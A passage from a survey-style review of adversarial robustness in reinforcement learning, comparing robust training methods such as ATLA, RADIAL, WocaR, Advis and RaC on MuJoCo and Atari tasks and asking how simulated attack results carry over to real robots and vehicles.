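Convex relaxation made the policies robust and, in some games, easy to certify. On Pong and Freeway, a program could prove at every step of the test episodes that no permitted change would alter the action, which protects the whole return in those episodes. On RoadRunner, the return didn't fall under attack, but the program could certify only 47.5% of the steps.

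### Training against a learned attacker

A smoothness penalty treats every change in the action as equally harmful. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries, 2021) instead trains the policy on the return it earns under attack. The objective is

max over π of min over ν of E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], with each action drawn from π(·|ν(s)),

where ν is the attacker's rule for replacing the true state s with a false one. Training alternates between the two sides:

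1. Hold the policy fixed, run it under attack, and update the attacker with the reward's sign reversed.
2. Hold the attacker fixed, run the policy under attack, and update the policy with the ordinary reward.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

ATLA trains its attacker as SA-RL does, which is slow when there are many readings. PA-ATLA (2022) uses the PA-AD attacker instead.

Neither method is guaranteed to find the minimum in the objective. The policy learns to resist the attackers it faces in training, so training against a poorly trained attacker adds little robustness. A strong attacker can also overwhelm a new policy. Andam and colleagues reduce this risk by gradually increasing the attack budget while the policy learns, which the original code didn't do.

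### Bounding the loss and estimating the worst case

Oikarinen and colleagues' RADIAL trains on an upper bound of the loss under attack, without running an attacker. For PPO, it replaces the probability of each recorded action with the least favourable probability that any permitted observation could produce:

L = E[−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_clip, 1 + ε_clip) × A)], with ρ = π_wc(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

A is the advantage, or how much better than expected an action did, and ε_clip is the width of PPO's band. π_wc is the lowest possible probability for actions that did better than expected and the highest for the rest.

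Suppose the cart's policy pushes right with probability 0.70 on the true reading, and false readings can move that probability anywhere between 0.50 and 0.85. If the push did 2 points better than expected, the loss is −2 in ordinary PPO and −2 × 0.50/0.70 = −1.43 in RADIAL. If it did 2 points worse, the loss is 2 in ordinary PPO and 2 × 0.85/0.70 = 2.43 in RADIAL. Narrowing the range reduces RADIAL's loss in both cases.

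RADIAL looks at one decision at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over several steps. WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, 2022) addresses this with a second critic, which learns the value of each action on the assumption that an attacker interferes from the next step on. Its training target is

y = r + γ min over â of Q_wc(s′, â),

where â ranges over the actions that permitted false observations could induce in the next state. If the worst-case values there are 40 for left and 55 for right, and the attacker can induce either push, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6. If the attacker can't make the policy push left, it is 55.5.

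The policy's loss then has the same form as PPO's, with Q_wc in place of the advantage:

L = −E[min(ρQ_wc, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_clip, 1 + ε_clip) × Q_wc)].

Here ρ is PPO's ordinary probability ratio. The full method adds the SA penalty, weighted by V(s) − min Q_wc(s, a), so that the penalty counts most in states where a wrong action would reduce the return most.

These formulas don't always match the code that produced the published results. Andam and colleagues found that RADIAL's original code used a different loss from its paper, and that WocaR's code left out the weights on the states. They also found a bug in the SGLD search of the original SA code, which later projects inherited. Early in training, the bug gave the search too little noise to move away from the true observation.

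### Reusing ordinary episodes

WocaR needs an extra network, and ATLA needs an attacker with its own training data. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which needs neither. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting the episodes that PPO has already collected. An episode's weight is

w = Πₖ π_wc(aₖ|sₖ)/π_old(aₖ|sₖ),

the product over its steps of the probability of each action under attack divided by the probability when PPO recorded it. The average of w times the return over all the episodes estimates the attacked return. Advis takes π_wc from RADIAL, so the new part is the multiplication across steps, which lets the harm accumulate.

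Let J be the clean return and J_wc the estimated return under attack. Andam and colleagues tried three losses to add to PPO's:

- −J_wc, which raises the attacked return directly;
- (J − J_wc)², which brings the two returns together;
- max(0, J − J_wc), which penalizes only a fall.

None of the three was best on every robot, so the choice of loss is one more setting to tune.

Multiplying the ratios across steps makes the estimate unstable. If every action in the cart example has a ratio of 0.50/0.70, the weight after ten steps is only 0.035, and over a long episode it falls close to zero. Advis therefore uses short stretches of an episode, raises the attack budget gradually and can rescale the weights to sum to one. The estimate is also only approximate for continuous actions, because RADIAL uses a different false mean for each recorded action, and there may be no single false observation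 that could produce them all.

### Setting a limit on the loss

Every method that adds a penalty needs a weight for it. Andam and colleagues, in their second paper of that month, the one on constrained training, replaced the fixed weight with a limit on how much return an attack may remove:

maximize J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ η × |J(π_k)|,

where π_k is the policy before the update and η is the tolerated share, such as 20%. They call the approach RaC (robustness as a constraint). A multiplier λ takes the place of the penalty weight, and after each batch the program sets

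λ ← max{0, λ + ν(C − η|J(π_k)|)},

where C is an upper bound on the loss under attack and ν is a learning rate. The weight goes up when the bound exceeds the limit and comes down when it doesn't. RaC-SA uses a corrected version of the SA bound for C, and RaC-Radial uses a new bound based on RADIAL. A third variant, RaC-Mono, requires instead that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

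The limit may be almost impossible to meet, because at γ = 0.99 the SA bound is so loose that a 20% tolerance would require the average total variation distance D to stay below 0.001. If λ keeps rising until it reaches its cap, which Andam and colleagues also tuned, RaC effectively becomes a fixed-weight penalty. It would still differ from the older methods because it rescales the penalty's gradient to the same size as the return's gradient, which may explain part of its success.

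The same paper gives a reason for combining RADIAL with the SA penalty. Its new bound is

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −[1/(1 − γ)] × E[A(s, a)] + α × E[D],

where a is an action chosen under attack, s is a state that the policy visits without an attacker, and α is a constant. The first term, which RADIAL reduces, measures how bad the induced actions are in familiar states. But an attack also leads the policy into other states, and the second term, the SA penalty, limits the damage from that.

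### The results of September 2026

Both papers trained PPO policies with two layers of 64 units for 2 million steps, using three training seeds. They attacked every selected policy with 2,328 learned attackers: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. The L∞ budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under any of the three attacks.

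| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR without SA | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |
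| RADIAL with SA | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| WocaR with SA | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 | 2,782 → 1,157 | 4,434 → 1,603 |

Knowing only that a policy had robust training is not much help in predicting how well it will perform under attack. On Walker2d, the methods' returns under attack range from 185 to 4,644 points, and the policy with the highest clean return has the lowest return under attack.

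Advis beat the five older methods on every robot, but Andam and colleagues tested those methods without the SA penalty that earlier work had often added to them. The constrained-training paper tested the combinations. With the SA penalty, RADIAL and WocaR both beat Advis on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, by over 1,800 points on Walker2d. Advis still has the best result on Hopper. WocaR's low scores without SA don't measure the original method, since its published objective includes an SA penalty.

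The two papers have the same authors and baseline figures, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also used the final attacks to pick their best policies. The returns vary a lot between episodes, with RaC-Radial's return of 4,644 on Walker2d having a standard deviation of 1,333.

### Training against altered actions

Training against an action attack follows the same pattern. Tan and colleagues defined the objective as

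max over θ of E[min over δ of R(s, a + δ)],

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and δ for a change within the budget. At each training step, they drew an action from the PPO policy, used the MAS attack to change it, carried out the changed action and updated the policy as usual.

The table shows the average rewards on the lunar landing task. A reward between 2.5 and 3 means the craft landed and shut off its engine, and a reward below 1 means it crashed or flew out of view.

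| Attack budget | Ordinary PPO, clean | Ordinary PPO, attacked | Robust PPO, clean | Robust PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| L2 | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The robust policies performed better with the attacker than without it. They were attacked at every step of their 15,000 training episodes, so they had no training on clean landings. Mixing clean and attacked episodes in training might recover some of the return lost in clean conditions.

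Tan and colleagues tested their policies with the same attack they used in training. Since MAS ignores the reward when it targets PPO, a policy could learn to withstand MAS and still fail against an attacker who knows which actions are harmful. They trained seven policies for each type of budget, a reasonable sample, but used only PPO.

### Comparing the two effects

Comparing the effect of the algorithm with the effect of robust training requires at least two algorithms, each trained with and without robust training, on the same task and with the same budget and attacks. The 2020 tests of SA-PPO and SA-DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d come close to meeting this requirement. The table gives the clean return and the lowest return under the five types of attack used.

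| Robot | Algorithm | Ordinary training | SA with SGLD | SA with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 3,302 → 606 | 3,068 → 1,609 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Walker2d | DDPG | 1,870 → 790 | 3,318 → 1,210 | 4,540 → 1,986 |

With ordinary training, PPO's return under attack is 128 points higher than DDPG's on Hopper and 124 points higher on Walker2d. The SA penalty added 490 to 1,003 points on Hopper and 420 to 1,555 on Walker2d. Someone with an ordinary DDPG policy would have gained far more by adding the penalty than by switching to PPO.

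The choice of algorithm still mattered after robust training. On Walker2d, SA-PPO led SA-DDPG by 1,258 points with SGLD but by only 90 with convex relaxation. A ranking of ordinary policies may therefore poorly predict the ranking of robust ones.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the DDPG figures come from the median of 11 training runs and the robust versions had an extra setting to tune. More importantly, it leaves out SAC and TD3, the algorithms most likely to compete with PPO today.

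Andam and colleagues repeated part of their work with A3C, which allows a second comparison, though without ordinary policies. This comparison uses the lowest returns under Robust Sarsa alone. Andam and colleagues don't restate the attack budgets for A3C, so the comparison assumes they were the same as for PPO.

| Robot | Algorithm | SA | RADIAL | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 3,796 | 4,028 | 4,119 |
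| HalfCheetah | A3C | 3,638 | 4,045 | 4,164 |
| Hopper | PPO | 1,363 | 859 | 1,613 |
| Hopper | A3C | 992 | 955 | 996 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 803 | 543 | 3,190 |
| Walker2d | A3C | 714 | 1,726 | 2,170 |

On HalfCheetah, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. On Hopper, the three methods differed by at most 41 points with A3C but by up to 755 with PPO. On Walker2d, RADIAL's return was three times as high with A3C as with PPO. A robust training method that works well with one algorithm may add little to another, so the two need to be tested together.

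There is no such comparison for DQN, but in Pong, switching to another algorithm couldn't have gained more than robust training did. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. The attack took DQN from the best possible score to the worst, and SA-DQN recovered all 42 points.

The evidence on action attacks is weaker, and the choice of algorithm may matter more for them. In Ayabe and colleagues' test with faulty motors, PPO kept 3,144 points more than SAC on HalfCheetah, a gap as large as many of the gains from robust training on observations. They didn't add robust training to PPO, SAC and TD3, so it's unclear whether robust training would have closed the gap.

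In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared PPO and SAC with two robust adversarial methods on a cart and pole with continuous force. They found that the ordinary algorithms coped about as well as the robust ones. They injected preset disturbances such as noise and sudden pushes, not attacks optimized against each policy, so the result doesn't contradict the gains above. But it suggests that someone who expects only ordinary faults may not need robust training.

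No study seems to have trained DQN, PPO, TD3 and SAC both with and without comparable robust training and then attacked all the policies in the same way. For SAC and TD3 in particular, it is unknown how much robust training matters compared with the choice of algorithm.

### What robust training costs

**Clean return.** Robust training can raise or lower the return without an attacker, depending on the task. SA-PPO had a higher clean return than PPO on Humanoid, while SA-DQN with convex relaxation lost 12% of its clean return on Freeway. In the 2026 results for Hopper, the two policies with the highest attacked returns, Advis and RaC-Radial, had clean returns of about 2,600, compared with 3,555 for SA. Neither 2026 paper lists a clean return for ordinary PPO, so their results show the trade-off between clean and attacked return among robust methods, but not how much robust training itself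 changes clean return.

**Computation.** Andam and colleagues and, for the RaC methods, their constrained-training paper give these training times for one HalfCheetah policy:

| Method | Hours |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.18 |
| Advis, batch size close to the others | 1.67 |
| SA | 2.19 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 |
| WocaR | 2.49 |
| RaC-SA | 2.50 |
| ATLA | 2.53 |
| RaC-Radial | 3.01 |
| RaC-Mono | 3.21 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 |

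In its standard form, with five simulations running in parallel and larger batches, Advis took 0.87 hours, less than PPO because of the larger batches. All these times are small compared with the 1,382 CPU-hours that the full set of attacks took for each method and robot. An ordinary policy needs that testing too.

The tuning search for Advis covered at least 90 combinations of settings, compared with at most 72 for SA. RaC removes the penalty weight but adds the tolerance η, a learning rate and a cap for the multiplier. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return under Robust Sarsa was 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4,680 with 20% and 3,769 with 50%, so a stricter tolerance doesn't reliably give a more robust policy. In the constrained-training tests, 20% was the most consistent choice.

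**Attacks outside the training budget.** Robust training aims at a stated budget, and its benefit can fade quickly beyond it. On Walker2d, where the training budget was 0.05, Andam and colleagues also ran Robust Sarsa with larger budgets:

| Method | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| RADIAL | 543 | 542 | 476 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |

Advis stayed ahead at every attack budget, but doubling the budget cut its return under attack by 71%. Anyone unsure how large an attack could be should test well above the training budget.

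A policy that withstands small worst-case changes to each pixel can still fail when the whole image changes in ordinary ways, such as in brightness or contrast. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested Atari policies under such changes and found that ordinary training produced more robust policies than adversarial training did. Adversarial training of this kind could therefore make the policy worse for a camera-based system that is more likely to encounter bad lighting than an attacker.

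## What simulated benchmarks leave out

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in simulation. Schott and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a simulator and the conditions of deployment. This gap can lower a policy's return even without an attacker, and it can change which policy resists attacks best. Someone who applies a simulated ranking to a real machine assumes that a real attacker could make the same changes and that the rest of the machine doesn't alter the effect of those changes. They also assume that the reward measures the harm that matters and that the simulated task resembles the real one.

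### An attack budget in physical units

Many studies of observation attacks on simulated robots use the same L∞ budgets, which Nakanishi and colleagues list. The budget for Hopper is 0.075. Zhang and colleagues apply this limit to normalized readings, so it isn't in metres or radians. If the normalization divides each reading by its standard deviation, the attacker can change every reading by up to 7.5% of that deviation.

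Converting the budget therefore requires the standard deviations. Hugging Face's *Decision Transformer model trained on medium trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* lists them for Hopper's 11 readings, based on recordings of a partly trained policy. *Decision Transformer model trained on medium-replay trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* lists them for data collected during training, and *Decision Transformer model trained on expert trajectories sampled from the Gym Hopper* lists them for recordings of an expert. The table shows these deviations multiplied by 0.075. The pages don't label the readings, so we assume they are in Hopper's usual order.

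| Reading | Medium | Medium-replay | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Torso angle | 0.23° | 0.27° | 0.19° |
| Thigh joint angle | 0.92° | 1.48° | 0.61° |
| Leg joint angle | 0.62° | 0.84° | 0.76° |
| Foot joint angle | 2.63° | 2.38° | 2.54° |
| Forward speed | 0.06 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Torso rotation speed | 2.9°/s | 3.4°/s | 3.5°/s |
| Foot joint rotation speed | 24°/s | 22°/s | 25°/s |

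None of these columns comes from the attack studies' training runs, and the choice of data changes the thigh figure by a factor of 2.4. The medium-replay column may be closest to those runs, because it covers data from throughout training, as the software's running averages do. Still, the changes are clearly small. Yet in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), a learned attacker with this budget cut an ordinary PPO policy's return on Hopper from 3,167 to 636, while random noise cut it only to 2,101.

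The same budget is too small for some sensors and too large for others. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a four-legged robot's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements while it walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°, more than ten times what the Hopper budget allows for the torso angle. The paper also describes the errors of modern joint encoders as negligible, whereas the Hopper budget allows the foot joint to be off by about 2.5°. A loose or badly calibrated encoder could produce an error that large, but the error would usually be steady and limited to one joint.

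The attacker changes all 11 readings at every step, 125 times a second, and chooses each change to suit the robot's current state. No ordinary fault would do all of this. It would take an intruder who can rewrite the data between the sensors and the policy, for example on the robot's own computer. Such an intruder could probably make much larger changes or send commands straight to the motors, so the small budget makes most sense as a limit on how much an intruder could change without being noticed.

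Even by that standard, some permitted attacks would be easy to notice. In the medium column, the attacker may switch the thigh angle's error from +0.92° to −0.92° in one 0.008-second step. The reported angles then imply an extra movement of about 230° per second, but the attacker may change the joint's reported speed by only 6.6° per second. A program that compared each angle with the previous one would catch the mismatch.

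In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier white-box attacks are less effective because they change all sensor readings indiscriminately. Their own attack learns which readings matter most and concentrates on those. This is also closer to what an intruder who controls only one or two sensors could do.

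### The rest of the control system

In most benchmarks, the false observation goes straight to the policy, and the policy's action goes straight to the simulated motors. A real controller has other components before and after the policy, and each can weaken or strengthen an attack.

A benchmark that alters the finished state estimate doesn't test the estimator, which combines several sensors into one estimate of the machine's position and motion. An attacker could add a constant 2.9° per second to a gyroscope's reading and stay within the Hopper budget for the torso's rotation speed. An estimator that adds up this rate over time would be wrong by 2.9° after one second, which is 12 times the budget for the torso angle. Many estimators correct this drift by using an accelerometer to find which way is down, so the true error may stay much smaller.

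Filters weaken some attacks more than others. A common filter adds 80% of its previous output to 20% of the new reading. If a false offset changes sign at every step, this filter shrinks it to about 11% of its size, but a constant offset eventually gets through in full. The filter also delays slow, genuine changes by about four steps, which makes an unstable machine harder to control even without an attack. A policy that ranks first against a rapidly changing attack may lose that advantage once a filter is in place.

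Real errors also tend to change gradually. Shi and colleagues found that an attacker trained in the standard way jumped between the largest positive and negative errors, unlike the errors they measured on the robot. They penalized abrupt changes and limited each error's change to 10% of its maximum per 0.02-second step. With this limit, an error takes at least 0.4 seconds to change from −3° to +3°, whereas the usual benchmark attacker can make that change in one step.

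Attackers also have more time in simulation, because the simulator pauses while they compute. On hardware, an attack that takes ten gradient steps has to finish them before the next action, or it will be designed for a state that has already passed. A learned attacker needs only one pass through its network, so a time limit would weaken gradient attacks more than learned ones.

Many policies for legged robots output target joint angles, which a simpler controller converts into motor forces. An attack that changes the target angle by a given percentage can therefore have a different effect from one that changes the force by the same percentage. Motors also have force limits, so if the commanded force is already at the maximum, an attacker can reduce the force but not increase it.

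A fallback controller can take over when the robot leans too far or its readings look implausible. This may prevent a fall, but the attacker can then try to keep the robot from doing useful work by triggering the fallback repeatedly. The ranking of the complete systems could then depend more on their fallback rules than on their policies.

### Falls that cost nothing

At each step, Hopper's reward is 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A fall ends the episode and stops further reward, but there is no penalty for the fall itself. Under attack, a policy that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, as does one that earns 3 points per step and falls after 333 steps. On a real robot, standing still would cause a delay, while falling could break a leg.

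Penalizing falls can reverse a ranking. Suppose policy X has a return of 1,500 under attack and falls in 60% of episodes, while policy Y has a return of 1,200 under attack and falls in 10%. With a penalty of C points per fall for repair and lost time, X scores 1,500 − 0.6C and Y scores 1,200 − 0.1C, so Y is better when C exceeds 600. Readers can't make this calculation from a published table that gives only the two returns.

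The reward can also lead the attacker away from the most harmful failures. When Shi and colleagues trained an attacker to minimize the walking policy's reward, it didn't make the robot fall. Their reward includes many penalties for poor walking, while a fall scores 0, so making the robot walk badly lowered the reward more than making it fall. An attacker trained with its own reward, including a penalty for every step the robot survived, did make the robot fall. Hopper doesn't have this problem because it rewards staying upright, but rewards for real robots often include many penalties like those for poor walking.

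### A few tasks carry most of the evidence

The published comparisons rely mainly on a few simulated robots, Atari games and small control tasks. When two studies report similar results on HalfCheetah, a quirk of that task could be the reason. Similarly, some attacks raised the return on Ant, possibly because of that task's reward.

Liu and colleagues describe their five MuJoCo robots as "closely mimicking real-world scenarios" because the tasks vary in difficulty and in the number of readings and actions. This variety makes a comparison broader, but it doesn't show that any of the tasks resembles a real machine.

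The standard tasks give the policy exact readings without delay, and the robots walk on flat ground or, in Swimmer's case, move through a simple fluid. Hopper's readings include the height and forward speed of its torso, but the real humanoid robot in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025), a Unitree G1, had no direct sensor for the position or linear velocity of its pelvis. Khor and Weng could have estimated both, but they judged the estimates too noisy for a fair test and removed both quantities from the reward. The walking policy that Shi and colleagues attacked receives 208 measurements of the ground's height and a history of joint movements. Hopper provides neither.

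The attacks in Liu and colleagues' study are also less realistic than the claim suggests. The attack budgets run from 25% to 200% of the current value, because the researchers wanted to see how performance changes with the size of the attack, not whether anyone would notice it. At 200%, an error in the opposite direction makes a joint bent 30° forwards appear to be bent 30° backwards. The MuJoCo tasks are still useful as a shared test, since they take little compute and many algorithms can solve them, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

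*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) tries to widen the coverage. It is an open-source benchmark with over 60 simulated tasks from eleven collections, including robot arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid, teams of agents and tasks with safety limits on speed or falling. Its full name is Robust-Gymnasium, and a user builds a test in three steps:

1. Choose a task.
2. Choose what to disrupt: the observation or reward, the action, or the environment itself. The disruption can be random noise, a deliberate attack, a change to the robot's body, or an outside event such as wind.
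3. Choose when the disruption acts, for example at every step, at intervals, or only after training.

Users can also combine disruptions, such as a noisy sensor and a gust of wind. Shi and colleagues found that, within the study's attack limits, no attack through observations, commands or outside forces alone could topple their robot in simulation, but attacks through any two of them together could. A benchmark that tests one channel at a time would have missed these failures.

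The benchmark's own experiments cover much less than its software offers, and all the tasks and disruptions it offers are simulated. Its tests of PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15, although the figure captions call this an adversary attack. In its demonstration of a deliberate attack, a large language model receives the task, the current state and the reward, and generates a false state. This harmed a PPO policy on Ant more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did. But the language model had no access to the policy's gradients and wasn't trained against that policy, so it may have been a weak attacker. Users can plug in a stronger one.

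### Attacks on real machines

Shi and colleagues provide the best evidence that a simulated attack can predict a real failure. They attacked a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kg. The policy had been part of a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The attacker could alter the robot's estimate of its orientation and could change the speed commands sent to it by up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second.

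The attack made the robot lose its balance both in simulation and on hardware when orientation errors could reach 3°, but failed in both when they were limited to 2°. On hardware, the team stopped each test just before the robot hit the ground. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was too coarse to show how closely the limits match. The true limit could be 2.1° in simulation and 2.9° in reality, and the results would look the same. The study also used one main policy on one robot, so although it shows that a weakness carried over to hardware, it doesn't show whether a ranking of policies would.

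*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* describes a 2026 test that produced similar failures on a small wheeled robot without using a simulator of it. A version of PPO with a safety limit learned to drive the robot around an indoor track. The attacker had no access to the policy's parameters. It learned an imitation of the policy and a model of the robot's movement from recorded drives, then used both to choose false observations.

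Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically 93 steps into a 300-step run. It never left the track in 20 runs without an attack or in 5 runs with random noise of the same size. Five runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45% under noise, but the robot failed in 89% of the runs under attack.

A workstation compressed each camera image into 128 numbers and passed them to the policy. This attack altered those numbers, along with the measured speed and turning rate, but left the scene and the camera image unchanged. A real attacker would need access to the workstation. The test did include real motors, delays and friction, and they didn't stop the attack.

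Attacks through the physical scene are harder to carry out. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and later activates with a visible patch. On a real TurtleBot3 robot with a camera and a laser scanner, the weakest of the earlier methods tested produced the intended behaviour in only 21.3% of trials. Backdoors differ from the attacks compared here, but real cameras and changing viewpoints could weaken an observation attack in the same way.

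The evidence from driving is less direct, because none of the models tested was trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or SAC. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three learned models on an Audi Q8 at three crossings in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each model predicted the path an expert driver would take over the next 20 steps. Two were behaviour cloning models, which copy expert driving directly, one with a plain network and one with a transformer. The third used a method based on GAIL, which also trains a second network to tell the model's paths from the expert's.

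Without an attack, the predicted endpoint was less than 0.1 metres from the true one. The table shows how many metres a ten-step PGD attack added to that error.

| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.24 | 7.93 | 5.80 | 6.32 |
| Transformer | 6.73 | 5.30 | 6.75 | 6.26 |
| GAIL-based | 5.79 | 7.91 | 5.21 | 6.30 |

A different model did best at each crossing, and the models' averages differ by only 6 centimetres. These figures don't support the conclusions of Mohan and Xie's team that the models have markedly different robustness and that the plain network suffered most under PGD. The clean errors also vary slightly between attack settings, which suggests that the models faced different traffic in each run. Traffic may therefore explain some of the differences between models.

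The attack budget has no consistent physical meaning either, because it allows a change of 0.05 in each of 97 inputs, whatever the unit. That is a small change in another car's position (5 centimetres) or speed (0.18 kilometres per hour). But if the road's curvature is in units of 1/metre, 0.05 turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The attack also changes inputs that can only be 0 or 1, and a simple check would reject the altered values.

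Above all, the test was open-loop, meaning that it compared the models' predictions with recorded driving and never let them steer the car. *AD²* (2026) calls open-loop tests insufficient and instead attacks driving systems in a closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what the system sees next. There, a car might correct a bad prediction a moment later, or a series of small errors might carry it out of its lane. Mohan and colleagues leave closed-loop tests on a real vehicle, fallback mechanisms and the time needed to compute an attack to future work.

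### Whether a ranking survives the move to hardware

No published study seems to have attacked policies from several reinforcement learning algorithms both in simulation and on hardware and compared the algorithms' robustness rankings in the two settings. Shi and colleagues say their method could compare different approaches, but leave this to future work. They note that a fair comparison would first require showing that each policy is about as good as its algorithm can make it on that robot.

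In the closest test, Khor and Weng took walking policies for the G1 humanoid from different points in two training runs, ranked them in simulation and on the real robot, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

For 13 policies that stepped in place, the correlation between the simulated and real rankings was below 0.25. Khor and Weng also trained a separate attacker against each policy to push on the simulated robot's joints and body. The ranking under these attacks matched the real ranking even less closely. They didn't attack the real robot, so this result shows only that return under attack in simulation poorly predicted ordinary performance on hardware.

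Five more policies were tested on a real surface of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, and in simulation, where pushes of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet represented the disturbance from that surface. When the score included posture and joint movement, the simulated and real rankings agreed perfectly. When it included only the steadiness of the torso, the correlation was −0.3. With five policies, −0.3 could easily be chance, but the same robots and tests gave very different results depending on the score.

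Khor and Weng propose ranking policies by a pessimistic estimate, which gives more weight to the bad moments in each simulation. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.55 for the 13 policies and 0.9 for the five. But those are the best results over several levels of pessimism, and someone choosing a policy before the hardware test wouldn't know which level to use.

Rankings have carried over from simulation to real robots much better in recent work on robot arms, where nobody attacked the policies. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), five policies had the same order in simulation and on the real robot. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in the same order as a separate real-robot benchmark, and in *DREAM* (2026) the simulated and real rankings of three policies matched on each of two tasks. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies in simulation was also better on the real robot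 in 8 of 9 cases, even though the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average.

These results may not conflict with Khor and Weng's. The robot-arm studies mostly compared different models, whereas Khor and Weng compared policies from late in training that probably performed about equally. Spearman's correlation also penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies, though such a swap does little harm. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each ranking mistake by the real performance that would be lost. A large gap in attacked return is therefore more likely to carry over to the real world than a small one, but nobody has tested this under attack.

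Such a test would be difficult. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) argues that recreating simulated scenes accurately enough for a real comparison is very hard, and checks its rankings on only one task. An attack makes the test harder, because the experimenter must also reproduce the attacker's changes. Shi and colleagues omitted external forces from their hardware test because they couldn't reproduce them accurately.

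### What simulation can do that hardware can't

Simulated attacks are still useful, because searching for the worst case on a real robot would destroy it. An attacker that trained for 2 million steps and made the robot fall every 250 steps would cause 8,000 falls. Andam and colleagues trained thousands of attackers against each policy in simulation, which nobody could do on hardware.

Standard push tests can miss failures that a learned attacker can cause. Shi and colleagues ran four such tests on a simple walking policy in simulation, using random or maximum forces of up to 100 newtons. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials, but a learned attacker with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded.

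Once engineers have found a failure in simulation, they can test it on the machine, with a safety harness or an early stop. Shi and colleagues did this and then retrained the policy with the learned attacker present in 5% of cases. In simulation, the robot's average speed error changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. On hardware, the retrained policy kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard, where the robot had quickly lost its balance under the original policy. The retrained policy also resisted new attacks with orientation errors of up to 5°.

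A high return under simulated attack is harder to check on hardware than a low one. A few hardware runs can't show that every other attack would fail, and the simulator may lack the delay or sensor error that a successful attack would exploit. Simulated attacks are therefore better evidence against a policy that fails than for one that survives.

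## Choosing the policy to deploy

Simulated attacks can show that a policy fails but not that it is safe, so choosing a policy is largely a process of elimination. It can follow this order:

1. Fix the threat model, including the norm and unit of the attack budget.
2. Set a floor on clean return, the least that the job requires.
3. Train several seeds of each candidate, meaning each combination of algorithm, settings and robust training method.
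4. Attack every trained policy that clears the floor.
5. Discard any policy that another one dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well both with and without the attacker, and better in at least one of the two.
6. Apply a decision rule, which should be in writing before the results come in.
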